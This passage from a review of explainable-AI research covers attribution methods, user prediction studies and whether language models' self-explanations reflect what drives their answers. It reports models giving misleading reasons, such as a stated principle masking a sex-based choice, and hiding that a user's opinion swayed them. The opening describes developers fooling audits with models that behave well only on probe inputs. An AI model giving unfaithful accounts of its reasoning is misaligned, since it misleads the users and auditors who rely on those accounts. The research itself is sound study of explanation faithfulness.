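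A dishonest developer can also exploit the gap between real and altered inputs. If an explanation method runs a model mostly on unrealistic inputs, the developer can build a model that behaves harmlessly on those inputs but discriminates among real applicants, and the feature scores would not reveal the discrimination. Decker and colleagues warn that the instability of these methods could allow malicious manipulation. Sarpong and Commey consider it well documented that manipulation can produce almost any attribution map while barely changing the prediction. An auditor should therefore check the scores against the model's decisions on real applications. The risk of such manipulation is the strongest practical reason to build explanations from realistic inputs, even for someone who only wants to know about the model.

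### Choosing more suitable comparisons

Researchers have begun to measure how far altered inputs lie from the data. *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (2026) estimates how likely an altered time series would be under the original distribution. It also uses two other statistics to compare whole sets of altered and original series. On those two statistics, the series altered by its method are closer to the original data than those altered by conventional masking.

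Kiourti and colleagues ask which inputs should count as similar when we test whether an explanation is stable. Two applicants with small debts and incomes of 29 and 31 are nearly identical, but they get different decisions from the loan model, so it would be a mistake to demand the same explanation for both. Kiourti and colleagues call an input x̃ similar to x only if it is close in two respects:

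|F(x) − F(x̃)| ≤ δ and ‖x − x̃‖ ≤ ρ

F is the model's raw score for its original answer, δ limits the difference in that score, and ρ limits the difference between the inputs. For each picture, the test trains a generator, a network that produces new pictures, to make copies that meet these conditions and keep the same label. It then measures how much the feature scores differ between the copies and the original. If a classifier treats two nearly identical pictures differently, the test doesn't count that against the explanation. It also doesn't detect this fragility, so a developer would have to test for it separately.

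Another line of work changes the baseline. With Integrated Gradients, the inputs on the line between the baseline and the actual input may make no sense. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (Murphy and Shrestha, 2026) illustrates the problem with a function of two features that has a single bump. Murphy and Shrestha moved the bump in a circle around the baseline and recorded the scores at one fixed point far from it. The scores changed substantially whenever the bump crossed the line between the baseline and that point. Murphy and Shrestha call these effects "shadows".

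Their method, Reveal-IG, replaces the single baseline with a distribution of inputs. It starts with a broad distribution, gradually narrows it around the actual input, and divides the change in the model's average output among the features. Averaging over many inputs weakens the shadows but doesn't remove them. Reveal-IG came first or second on every measure reported for 1,000 photographs and two image classifiers. Some of those measures blur or remove pixels, so they have the same problem as the scores for text.

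A distribution of inputs can also be unrealistic. For photographs, Reveal-IG varies every pixel independently, and samples from its broadest distribution look like static. For tables, it combines values from different people, as interventional SHAP does. An explanation for someone with an income of 140 could still use an applicant with that income and a debt that only low earners have. The scores no longer depend on one badly chosen baseline, but they still depend partly on how the model treats inputs unlike any it was trained on.

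## What people can predict after seeing an explanation

The theorems about feature scores concern what an ideal reader could infer from the scores. B may infer less, or something false. To find out what people learn from explanations, researchers show them explanations and then ask what the model will output for other inputs. They call a model simulatable if people can predict its outputs, and count an explanation as useful if it improves those predictions.

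### How the tests work

*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) distinguishes two versions of the test. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and predicts the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, a person sees an input and its output, then predicts the output for an altered version of that input. With the loan model, a person doing forward simulation might predict the decision for an income of 35 and a debt of 12. A person doing counterfactual simulation might see that the model refused B, then predict what it would have decided if B had earned 29.

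The score is the share of correct guesses:

accuracy = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[gᵢ = f(xᵢ)]

Here gᵢ is the person's guess for input xᵢ, and the bracket equals 1 if the guess matches the model's output and 0 otherwise, whether or not that output is correct. In a study of bird photographs, *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) gives participants credit for choosing the species that the classifier chose, even when the classifier was wrong. A birdwatcher who named every bird correctly would get no credit for the photographs that the classifier got wrong.

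A careless test can measure something other than understanding. If a model is correct on 90% of the test cases, someone who knows the right answers can score 90% without reading any explanation, by predicting that the model will be right every time. Hase and Bansal prevent this by using equal numbers of correct and incorrect outputs. In their forward test, they also ask about different cases from the ones they explain, because an explanation can reveal the model's output. LIME explanations, for example, include the model's predicted probability. They also measure how well people predict before seeing any explanations, since people can learn a good deal from examples alone.

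These precautions affect how we should read the 2018 user study of Anchors, the method that explains an output with a sufficient rule. Hase and Bansal point out that this study, unlike theirs, did not balance the cases by whether the model was right. It also let people skip inputs, which favours narrow rules because people can choose to answer only where the rule applies.

Tests with people are slow and expensive, so some researchers now use language models instead. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that these models can work out the answer without using the explanation. If a model can do this, its results show little about what B would learn from the explanation.

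### Five kinds of explanation compared

Hase and Bansal tested how well 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics could predict the outputs of two networks. One network classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted from personal records whether someone earned more than $50,000. In the forward test, the students studied 16 examples of a network's outputs and predicted its outputs for new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted again. In the counterfactual test, they predicted the outputs for altered inputs twice, and saw explanations of the original outputs only in the second round. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) uses a similar two-round test for language models' explanations of their own answers.

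Each student worked with one kind of explanation at a time. LIME gave weights to five features, and Anchors gave a rule. A prototype method showed the learned example that most resembled the input. A decision boundary method showed a series of edits that led to a different output, similar to a counterfactual explanation. A composite method combined all four.

Before seeing any explanations, the students predicted about 63% of the outputs correctly for reviews and 71% for personal records. Guessing would give 50% for both. The table shows how many percentage points they gained in the second round. The first two columns split the answers by type of data, and the last two split the same answers by type of test.

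| Explanation | Records | Reviews | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +11.3 | +1.0 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchors | +5.0 | +1.7 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +1.7 | +3.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision boundary | +5.3 | −1.9 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +0.3 | +3.8 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only two of the twenty results are statistically significant: LIME on personal records and prototypes in the counterfactual test. The margins of error are about 8 to 13 points, so other methods may have helped by several points without the test detecting it. But even if no method had any effect, we would expect about one of the twenty results to be significant by chance. No group repeated the test without explanations, so part of any gain may come from seeing the same cases a second time. The prototype result is also harder to interpret because that method uses its own network instead of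 explaining an existing one.

One test item shows how explanations can fail. The network rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. The altered version replaced "bittersweet" with "teary", "rich" with "vibrant" and "human" with "devoid", and the network rated it negative. After seeing explanations, the students got 7 of 13 answers right, which is close to guessing. The Anchors rule was that "bittersweet" was enough for a positive rating, but this rule doesn't cover a sentence without that word. LIME had given all three replaced words small weights, which wrongly suggested that replacing them would change little.

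Hase and Bansal acknowledge that their altered sentences, which contain phrases such as "devoid events", are often unlike real reviews. They keep them because a model will still respond to such inputs, and they want to test whether people can predict how. *One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020) describes a test with even stranger inputs, in which people predict how a classifier will respond to a selection of patches from a photograph. Scores on tests like these partly reflect how well people predict a model's behaviour on out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which may be harder than predicting its behaviour on ordinary ones.

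### Finding the cause without predicting the output

People can learn which feature mattered without learning to predict the model's output. *Evaluating XAI* (van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues, 2021) compared two ways of explaining the advice of a system that helps people manage their diabetes. One gave a rule for the advice, and the other gave an example of a similar past situation. The researchers expected rules to work better because a rule states where the advice changes. People who saw rules were better at identifying the factor that had decided the advice, but neither rules nor examples taught people to predict what the system would advise.

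This is awkward for Buijsman, who cites user studies to support giving people rules. One possible defence is that a rule explaining one piece of advice may not cover the next situation, so people would have to work out the system's general behaviour from many separate rules. Buijsman's explanatory rules at least cover cases on both sides of a threshold.

The result is similar for image classifiers. A saliency map highlights the regions of an image with the highest feature scores. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues ran an online experiment in which only some participants saw these maps. The maps helped people notice some of the image features that the network was sensitive to, but helped them very little to predict its output for new images. Alqaraawi and colleagues conclude that researchers should look beyond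 explanations of single cases.

A highlighted region is rather like telling B only that income caused the refusal.

### Short models, long models and unusual apartments

The largest experiments on predicting a model's output showed some participants the entire model. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated apartment prices with the help of a model that calculated each price as a weighted sum of features. Each participant saw a version with either two or eight features, and with the weights either visible or hidden. All versions gave the same rounded price for almost every apartment, so differences in what people did came from how the researchers presented the model.

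In the first two experiments, with 1,250 and 750 people, participants also had to predict the model's price before seeing it. Those who saw two features and their weights predicted it most accurately. The weights were simple, at $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, and in a pilot for the third experiment people seemed to memorise them. People who saw eight features and their weights made the least accurate predictions, although they had the most information about the model. This supports White and d'Avila Garcez's concession that an accurate equation can be too complicated for most users.

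Near the end, participants reached an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $700,000 to its predicted price for the two extra bathrooms, which was far too much. Participants who could see the weight for bathrooms corrected the price less than those who couldn't see any weights, even though seeing it might be expected to help them spot the problem.

Predicting a model's output and judging whether it is right are different tasks. People who couldn't see the weights predicted a lower price than the model gave, apparently because they assumed it would adjust for the odd layout. That assumption was wrong, but it may have helped them reach a more sensible price of their own. The researchers had invented that apartment, so nobody could check its price. But for a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people who saw the weights also made larger errors in their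 own estimates than people who didn't, and people with no model made the smallest.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment itself. In their third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price before they learned that there was a model, and seeing the weights no longer made them worse at correcting it. In the fourth, with 800 people, some participants saw a message that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. Without the message, people who saw the weights corrected the model less, as before. Both groups corrected the model more when they saw the message, and the difference between them was no longer significant.

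The researchers had also suggested that people stuck to their earlier prediction of the model's price. This can't be the whole explanation, because the effect still appeared in the fourth experiment, which didn't ask for such a prediction.

### Warnings about unusual inputs

A message about an unusual apartment is similar to the bank's warning that C's income is outside the training range. *Warnings and Endorsements* tests such messages more directly. In an online experiment, people corrected a model by about the same amount on familiar and unusual cases, although they should correct it more on cases unlike its training data. Participants who saw both kinds of case made predictions that were 143% to 176% further from the best possible prediction than those of participants who saw only one kind.

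In a second experiment, a warning about unusual feature values reduced this distance by an average of 35%. A message that the values were normal reduced it by 28%, and using both messages reduced it by 49%. The messages also worked in a third experiment with values only slightly outside the training range, like D's income of 180. So it may be worth telling B that an income of 28 is well within the training range, as well as warning C and D.

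General warnings have had less effect. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allows judges to use machine advice only if it comes with warnings about its limitations. *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations* reports an experiment in which 878 Americans with jury experience considered fifty past bail cases. The warnings changed participants' estimates of how likely defendants were to reoffend, and how confident they were, but not their bail decisions. Participants also got no better at identifying the defendants who did reoffend.

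A general warning applies equally to every defendant, so it can't help anyone decide which predictions to doubt. But the two sets of experiments also differ in other ways. A small change in an estimated price counts as a correction, whereas a small change in an estimated risk may leave a yes-or-no decision unchanged.

### When the cases change

Warnings would matter less if people noticed for themselves when a model's input was unlike its training data. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, tested this with 1,296 people in each of three tasks. In two of them, participants predicted whether defendants would break the terms of their release before trial or reoffend within two years. The models had been trained only on defendants aged at least 25 or 26, and half of the test cases involved younger defendants. In the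 third task, participants identified people's professions from short biographies, some of which were shorter than any in the training data.

The table gives the percentage of correct predictions when people worked without any help, and when the model worked alone:

| Task | People, familiar cases | Model, familiar cases | People, unfamiliar cases | Model, unfamiliar cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking terms of release | 60.9 | 68.4 | 55.9 | 55.0 |
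| Reoffending | 60.0 | 65.5 | 54.5 | 56.1 |
| Profession | 63.5 | 84.1 | 68.4 | 76.6 |

Even with explanations of the model's predictions, people did worse than the model alone on familiar cases in all three tasks. On unfamiliar cases the gap was generally smaller, but people never did significantly better than the model. The gap shrank partly because the model did worse on unfamiliar cases. Liu and colleagues chose which cases to leave out of training to make that drop large, so the figures don't measure how much a model's performance typically drops on unfamiliar cases.

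People did behave differently on unfamiliar cases. In the two crime tasks, they agreed with the model less often, including when it was wrong, which suggests that they noticed some of its mistakes. With biographies, they agreed with it more often. A bank therefore can't assume that its staff will become more cautious when someone like C applies.

Some participants could change a defendant's age or record and see how the model's prediction changed. They took about 12 minutes, compared with 7 for the others, but made no better decisions. In an exploratory analysis, they were more likely to name age and race as important and less likely to name the features that most affected the model's predictions.

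This is weaker evidence against showing input sensitivity than it may seem, because Liu and colleagues asked people to predict what defendants would do, not what the model would output. Someone can understand a model well without knowing when it is right. They also cite an earlier study by Cheng and colleagues in which interactive explanations improved people's understanding of a model.

### What people like and what helps them

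People's ratings of explanations may not show how well the explanations help them predict. Hase and Bansal asked their students to rate from 1 to 7 whether an explanation showed "why the system thought what it did". The composite was among the two highest-rated kinds for both reviews and records, but for records it improved predictions by only 0.3 points. Among individual answers in the counterfactual test for reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points, so the ratings may be unrelated to how well people predict, or modestly related.

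Other experiments show the same gap between opinion and performance. In the crime tasks, people found the model's help more useful when they could change the features themselves, although doing so didn't improve their decisions. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues found this gap in a 2026 study that included professional fraud analysts, so the problem persists with newer methods and professional users.

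People are sometimes more confident when they are right. Participants in the bird study rated their confidence on four levels, and with one method they averaged 2.95 when they were right and 2.32 when they were wrong. In the first apartment experiment, people reported slightly more confidence in the model with two visible weights than in the one with eight hidden ones, but they followed its prices no more closely. This difference in confidence did not appear in the second experiment.

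### Choosing an explanation for the task

If B wants to predict the model's output for other ordinary applicants, the evidence favours a short rule that covers both refusals and approvals. The main evidence is two large experiments in which the apartment model with two visible weights was easier to predict. However, participants saw the complete model, whereas a bank with a complicated model would have to use an approximate rule, and people might trust that rule in the cases where it fails.

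Naming a single cause is better suited to checking or contesting a decision than to predicting one. The diabetes study and the saliency maps both suggest that people can learn which feature mattered, but this did little to improve their predictions. This isn't a failure if the person only wanted to know whether the bank had used the right income.

The best evidence on unusual inputs concerns warnings. People correct a model better when they know which cases are unusual, but this doesn't show that they can predict the model's output. None of these experiments gave people a general statement about unfamiliar inputs, such as "the model refuses every income above 200", and then asked them to predict new cases. The apartment experiments come closest, because the weight for bathrooms applied to strange layouts as well as ordinary ones. They also suggest that the bank should give C a warning along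 with such a statement, since people who know what a model will do can be too ready to accept its output.

All of this evidence comes from people with less at stake than B. The students classifying reviews and the participants pricing apartments had nothing to gain from a different output. An applicant who wants a loan might read an explanation more carefully, or might mistake it for a promise from the bank.

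## Whether language models' own explanations predict their answers

In most of the experiments so far, the explanation came from a separate program or from researchers who already knew how the model worked. A language model can write its own explanation. Suppose the bank replaces its loan model with a language model that reads B's application, refuses it and adds, "The income is too low to support a loan." This is a self-explanation, the model's account of why it gave an answer. B can read it without training and can ask for more detail. But a language model writes its reasons the same way it writes any other text, and the reason it gives may have had no influence on the refusal.

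Researchers call a self-explanation faithful if it reflects what led the model to its answer. Nobody can read those reasons directly from the model's calculations, but researchers can check whether the explanation helps anyone predict what the model will do on a similar question.

### How the test works

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ran this test on a large scale. It is a form of counterfactual simulation with five steps:

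1. A language model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. The researchers choose an altered version of the question.
3. A predictor, which can be a person or a second language model, sees the original question, the answer and the altered question, and predicts the model's new answer.
4. The predictor makes the same prediction with the explanation in view.
5. The model answers the altered question, and the researchers count the correct predictions.

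The altered question might give B an income of 35. A predictor who knows only that the model refused B might expect another refusal. If the model had explained that incomes below 30 are too low, the predictor would expect an approval. The model's new answer shows whether the explanation helped or misled the predictor.

An explanation can't improve predictions much if they are already good. Mayne and colleagues therefore divide the improvement by the largest one possible, and call the result Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG):

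NSG = (A_with − A_without) / (1 − A_without)

The two values of A are the shares of correct predictions with and without the explanation. Suppose a predictor gets 70 of 100 altered applications right without explanations and 79 with them. The improvement is 9 points out of a possible 30, so the NSG is 30%. Going from 90 to 93 also gives 30%, while falling from 70 to 64 gives −20%. The measure becomes unstable when predictions are nearly perfect. At 98 out of 100, one more correct prediction would give an NSG of 50%.

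The result also depends on which altered questions the researchers choose. Suppose a model answers that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea and explains this by giving their weights. If the next question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, the predictor has to know what weight the model would give for a dollar bill, which the explanation doesn't include. Mayne and colleagues avoided such questions by using pairs of real cases that differ in at most two features, which also kept the altered inputs realistic.

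### Gains on short, structured cases

The cases came from seven datasets, on subjects such as heart disease, diabetes, income and employees who leave their jobs. Each case had two possible answers. The researchers tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions. The models included leading ones from early 2026, such as GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Five smaller or cheaper models made the predictions.

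Every model's explanations improved the predictors' accuracy, by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points, which corresponds to an NSG of 11% to 36.5%. For the best models, explanations removed about a third of the predictors' errors. The average NSG was 42.8% for diabetes but only 6% for moral dilemmas about whom a car should hit.

Mayne and colleagues then asked whether a model explains itself better than an outsider could. They replaced each explanation with one written by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. The table shows the NSG for the three strongest models in each family:

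| Model family | Own explanation | Outside model's explanation | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | +3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | +1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | +4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | +2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | +2.7 |

In every family, a model's own explanation helped predictors more than an outside model's did, even when the outside model was stronger. The researchers conclude that models have privileged access, meaning information about themselves that an outside observer lacks. The advantage is statistically reliable but small. An outside model's explanation provided about nine-tenths of the benefit, so a capable model that saw only the question and the answer could supply most of what the predictors learned.

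The remaining tenth may not require a model to examine its own workings. A model that treats age as the main risk factor for heart disease will probably rely on age when it answers and mention age when it explains, simply because it associates age with the disease.

Some explanations were highly misleading, which the researchers define as all five predictors getting the new answer wrong after reading the explanation. This happened in 5.8% of cases for Gemini 3 Flash and 15.1% for the smallest Qwen model. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, explaining that when the numbers were equal, it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Both choices would kill the men, so their sex is a more likely reason for the answer than the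 stated principle.

When models predicted people's incomes, misleading explanations were more common if the altered case had a different education or occupation, but no more common if it had a different race, sex or age. This is mildly reassuring for an applicant who worries that models systematically hide reasons of the latter kind. However, the models had no obvious incentive to conceal anything in these tests, and Mayne and colleagues leave open what would happen if they had one.

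Some wrong predictions were unavoidable because the models sometimes gave different answers to the same question. Repeated runs of Qwen3-32B showed that even someone who knew its most likely answer to every question could reach an NSG of only 77.8%. Its explanations achieved 35.6%, so inconsistency accounts for only part of the shortfall.

### No gain on unusual behaviour

Six months later, *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) found no such benefit in messier material. The study used language models' responses to open-ended prompts, most of them from real users. An investigating model picked out unexpected behaviour in the responses. It then edited the prompt in several ways, typically sampling 30 responses to each version, to find what made the behaviour more or less common.

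In one case, a user asked Gemma-3-27B about a program with a function randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 responses, the model answered that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, but the function returns numbers from 2 to 11. When the investigator renamed the two parameters "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 responses. The original names seem to have caused the mistake, since the calculation was the same.

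Predictors then had to judge whether an edit would change a behaviour. The correct answer was "yes" if the edit had changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and "no" if it had changed it by at most 15. The researchers tested five predictors, from the fairly small Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8, on the behaviour of two models, Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B. The predictions were no better with the model's own explanation than without it.

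The researchers also trained both models to write explanations like the investigator's reports, which list causes and the edits that support them. These explanations helped the weakest predictors but made the strongest ones worse. The trained models described specific edits very confidently but were often wrong. A strong predictor could already predict the effects of many edits well from the conversation alone, so wrong explanations were more likely to make its predictions worse.

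Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the conflict with the earlier result may come from differences between the tasks. A patient's record has only a few features, so a model that mentions the important ones will help the predictor. A long conversation contains hundreds of details, and the cause may be one that nobody would think to mention, like the name of a parameter.

The choice of cases probably matters too. The investigator looked for surprising behaviour, for which the obvious explanation would often be wrong, while the medical and income cases were ordinary. A model might explain its ordinary answers fairly well and its strange ones badly, in which case both studies' findings would be correct.

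The results may also differ because predictors in the first study saw only the model's answer, while those in the second read its whole response, which may already have contained much of what an explanation would add. Differences in the predictors' strength are a less likely reason, since explanations from the untrained models didn't help even the weaker predictors. Researchers could separate these possibilities by repeating the test on unusual behaviour while showing predictors only the final answer, and by adding ordinary responses to the same kinds of prompt.

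Karvonen and colleagues found that predictors did no better when given any of three tools that translate a model's internal activity into words or labelled features. With the conversation alone, Claude Opus 4.8 had an AUROC of 0.81 for predicting how edits would affect Gemma-3-27B's behaviour, and none of the tools raised it. The tools often detected both the edited detail and the behaviour but hardly ever connected them. One tool's output explicitly stated the causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

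### What people gain

Both studies used language models as predictors. Hong and Roth also tested 28 people in a January 2026 study. GPT-4 had answered yes-or-no questions that require some general knowledge, such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?", and the participants had to predict its answers to follow-up questions. The researchers called the model a robot.

People predicted 61.4% of the answers correctly without explanations and 63.4% with them, a difference of about 14 answers in 700 that could easily be chance. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Explanations that make people much more confident in their predictions but hardly more accurate could leave them worse off.

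The participants' notes suggest why the gain was small. Explanations helped when they stated a criterion that also applied to the follow-up question, but were little use when the follow-up changed a condition they hadn't mentioned. Sometimes they distracted people. One explanation compared mail carriers with workers in more dangerous jobs, and a participant took this to mean that the model would call police officers' work dangerous.

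Language models in the same study appeared to gain far more. Explanations raised a weaker model's accuracy by about 30 points and a stronger model's by about 15. The scoring method may account for part of this. On one set of questions, the weaker model started at 40.5%, below the 50% expected from random guessing, probably because it could decline to guess. An explanation could then raise its score just by making it more willing to answer. On questions that people also answered, machine predictions matched human ones only about 60% of the time, so a large gain for a machine is poor evidence that a person would benefit.

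### A single word or a fuller account

The case for single-cause explanations would be stronger if naming the most important part of an input helped someone predict the model's answers. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested this by comparing feature scores, put into words, with the models' own explanations. Three language models with seven or eight billion parameters answered questions about Wikipedia passages. For each of 1,204 questions, GPT-5 mini predicted the model's answer to another question about the same passage.

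An attribution program found the words and sentences in the passage that most affected the model's answer. The researchers inserted them into fixed phrases such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". They also tried having another language model reword the evidence more fluently. The self-explanations were either a justification written after the answer or the step-by-step reasoning that the model wrote before it. The table shows how many percentage points each explanation added to the share of answers that GPT-5 mini predicted exactly:

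| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important word | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |
| Most important sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| Sentence and word together | +8.9 | +8.1 | +8.8 |
| Fluent rewording of the evidence | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| Justification after the answer | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Step-by-step reasoning before the answer | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |

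The most important word is the closest thing here to a single-cause explanation, and it didn't help at all, which fits the experiments on diabetes advice and saliency maps. But a word taken from a passage is harder to interpret than a feature of a loan application, because "1263" means little outside its sentence, while "income" has a clear meaning and a known value for B. The same comparison with tables of data would be a fairer test of whether it helps to tell B that income was the cause.

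Fuller accounts did better, but length alone doesn't explain the results. A justification written after the answer is a complete explanation in ordinary language, yet it added less than a third as much as the best sentence. Fluency doesn't explain the results either, since the smoothly worded evidence was among the least useful.

Most of the large gain from step-by-step reasoning came from information about the passage and the question, rather than about the model being predicted. When Hong and Roth used Llama's reasoning to predict the other two models, it added 18 points on average, compared with 24 for Llama itself. In one example, the follow-up question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and the reasoning included the fact that the passage mentioned only an Office of Western Medicine. Any careful model would decline to answer after reading that. In the January study,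 where questions relied on general knowledge, step-by-step reasoning was no better than a justification written after the answer.

Hong and Roth also trained small models to imitate the three original ones, with and without explanations in the training data. Only step-by-step reasoning consistently improved the imitations. The sentences the attribution program chose helped GPT-5 mini make predictions without further training, but did not reliably help when used to train the small models.

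### Predictors that bypass the explanation

A machine can do well at these tests without using the explanation. *ConSim*, a 2025 framework for such tests, has a language model predict a text classifier's outputs. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, published in September 2026, repeats that work and extends it to feature scores and written reasons. The classifier got half of the test cases wrong, so a predictor that always gave the correct label would score 50%.

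Some predictors scored above 70% on several datasets after seeing only a description of the task and the names of the possible answers, with no explanations or examples of the classifier's outputs. To score that high, they must have matched at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes, presumably because the same texts mislead both kinds of model. Adding explanations changed few of their predictions. It raised scores slightly for three of the four predictors and lowered them for the fourth, Llama-3.1-8B. On film reviews, the predictions agreed with the right answers almost 100% of the time, whatever else the predictors had seen.

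The researchers showed that an obvious remedy, hiding the meaning of the answers by calling them "Class 0" and "Class 1", rewards explanations that merely name the predicted class. With the meaning hidden, the predictor has to learn from the examples and explanations which class is which. The researchers made up an "explanation" that gave only the class's real name, such as "surgeon" for a biography in Class 0. It beat every real method of the same type, although it provided no information about how the classifier worked.

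NSG compares predictions with and without an explanation, so a predictor that solves the task itself raises both scores and does not create a false gain. But if the predictor ignores the explanation, even a perfect one will get an NSG of zero, which hides a real gain. Findings of no benefit are therefore open to doubt, including the one for unusual behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues' results partly answer this doubt. Explanations from the trained models changed how well their predictors performed, so the predictors were evidently reading them.

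The positive results have the opposite problem, since an explanation can help a predictor solve the task without giving it any information about the model. The best available check is to compare a model's own explanation with one written by another model. By this check, only 2 to 4 points of the NSG in the study by Mayne and colleagues depended on which model wrote the explanation. The rest still helps a user who only wants to predict the next answer, but it is much weaker evidence that the explanation describes what went on in the model.

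The predictors in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering. Larger ones might make better use of explanations, but they would also be better at solving the task without them. The paper recommends including extra cases that the model being explained gets wrong, choosing tasks that are hard to solve from general knowledge, and reporting results for several predictors separately.

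### Training models to give predictive explanations

Developers can train models to write explanations that help others predict their answers. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) reward a model when its step-by-step reasoning lets a second model predict its answer to an altered question. When the reasoning fails, the first model rewrites it up to ten times, until the second model predicts correctly. Hase and Potts then train the first model to produce the successful versions and avoid the failed ones.

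The first tests used planted cues, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. The altered question is the same one without the cue. Good reasoning attributes the answer to the cue when, and only when, the cue changed the answer. The model can still defer to professors, as long as its reasoning makes this clear.

One question was whether a woman had done wrong by eating a doughnut her husband was saving, and the user added that they thought the answer was no. Before training, the model answered no without indicating that the user's opinion had influenced it. After training, it wrote that it would normally answer yes, but "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective."

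The training worked very well for cues. Before training, the reasoning of the model gpt-oss-120b on a set of logic problems revealed the influence of 12% of the cues that had changed its answer. After training it revealed 87%, with false alarms below 3%. A measure that combines missed cues and false alarms improved by 31 to 48 points on four datasets. Telling a model how the test worked also helped, but much less.

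Training improved predictions by only about 2 points on more general changes, for which a language model wrote related questions, for example by asking about the least instead of the most. On two of the four datasets, predictions improved just as much without the reasoning, because the model's answers had become more consistent. Training on either cues or general changes did not improve results on the other.

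Even among cues, training did little for those that argued against an answer, such as a note marking it as incorrect. For Qwen3-235B, the combined measure rose from 53% to 57% on these cues, compared with a rise from 34% to 72% on cues that favoured an answer. Hase and Potts conclude that such training may need a wide variety of examples. A bank that trained its model to report when an applicant's job title had influenced its answer could not assume that the model would also report the influence of a missing document.

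Karvonen and colleagues also tested their trained models on planted cues, which had not been part of the training. The larger model's accuracy at recognising when a cue was responsible for its answer rose from 59% to 68%, while the smaller model's did not improve. Claude Opus 4.8, which read the same conversations but had not produced the answers, scored 64%. When the user had stated an opinion, Opus always attributed the answer to that opinion, even when the answer would have been the same without it.

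### Whether models can name the change that would flip their answer

B might ask the bank's language model what would have led to an approval. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, put questions like this to seven models. In one task, a model judged from age and education whether a person earned more than $50,000, then had to change the person's details so that its answer would flip. There were only 1,920 combinations of age and education, so the researchers could run the model on all of them and find the one nearest the original that flipped the answer. Two other tasks, about house prices and heart disease, had four features each.

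Without further instructions, the models usually named changes that worked but were far larger than necessary, like telling B that an income of 150 would have been enough. OpenAI's o3 succeeded every time, but in the heart disease task it overshot the smallest change that would have worked by half of the greatest possible distance. In 46% of the cases where it had to turn a cheap house into an expensive one, it chose the largest house allowed, with five bedrooms, four bathrooms and 10,000 square feet.

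When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, the models often made changes that were too small. In the income task, the average share of changes that flipped the answer fell from 97% to 36%. No model found the smallest working change more than 32% of the time in any task. B might now hear that an income of 29 would be enough, apply again and be refused again.

Mayne and colleagues investigated why the changes failed. The models' answers were consistent enough to predict. With Llama 3.3 70B, 91% of the failed changes also failed under all 50 rewordings of the task. Measuring distance wasn't always the difficulty either, since o3 chose the closest of four options correctly in all 1,000 trials. A better clue came from 30 samples of reasoning by a version of DeepSeek-R1. It compared possible changes carefully, but treated the decision as that of another model whose behaviour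 it couldn't check, and never worked out what it would itself have answered. Instructing it to do so raised its success rate only from 21% to 23%.

The seven models date from 2024 and 2025. The researchers point out that ordinary training never rewards a model for predicting its own answers. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B to do this, using tens of thousands of yes-or-no questions about whether a particular edit would change something the model had done. Both models became much better at answering new questions, including ones from a different source of conversations, and roughly matched Claude Opus 4.8. However, judging an edit that someone else proposes is easier than finding the right one, and the models' written explanations still named edits that didn't work.

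The training gave no sign of privileged access. Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B each learned to predict both themselves and each other from the same amount of data, and neither predicted itself better than the other model predicted it. Earlier experiments with planted cues disagree on this point, and the result also seems to conflict with the small advantage that self-explanations had on medical and income data. In that comparison, however, the outside model had seen only one answer from the model it was explaining, whereas here it had learned from almost 24,000 examples. If the advantage comes from a model's familiarity with its own habits, an outside model could learn those habits from enough examples.

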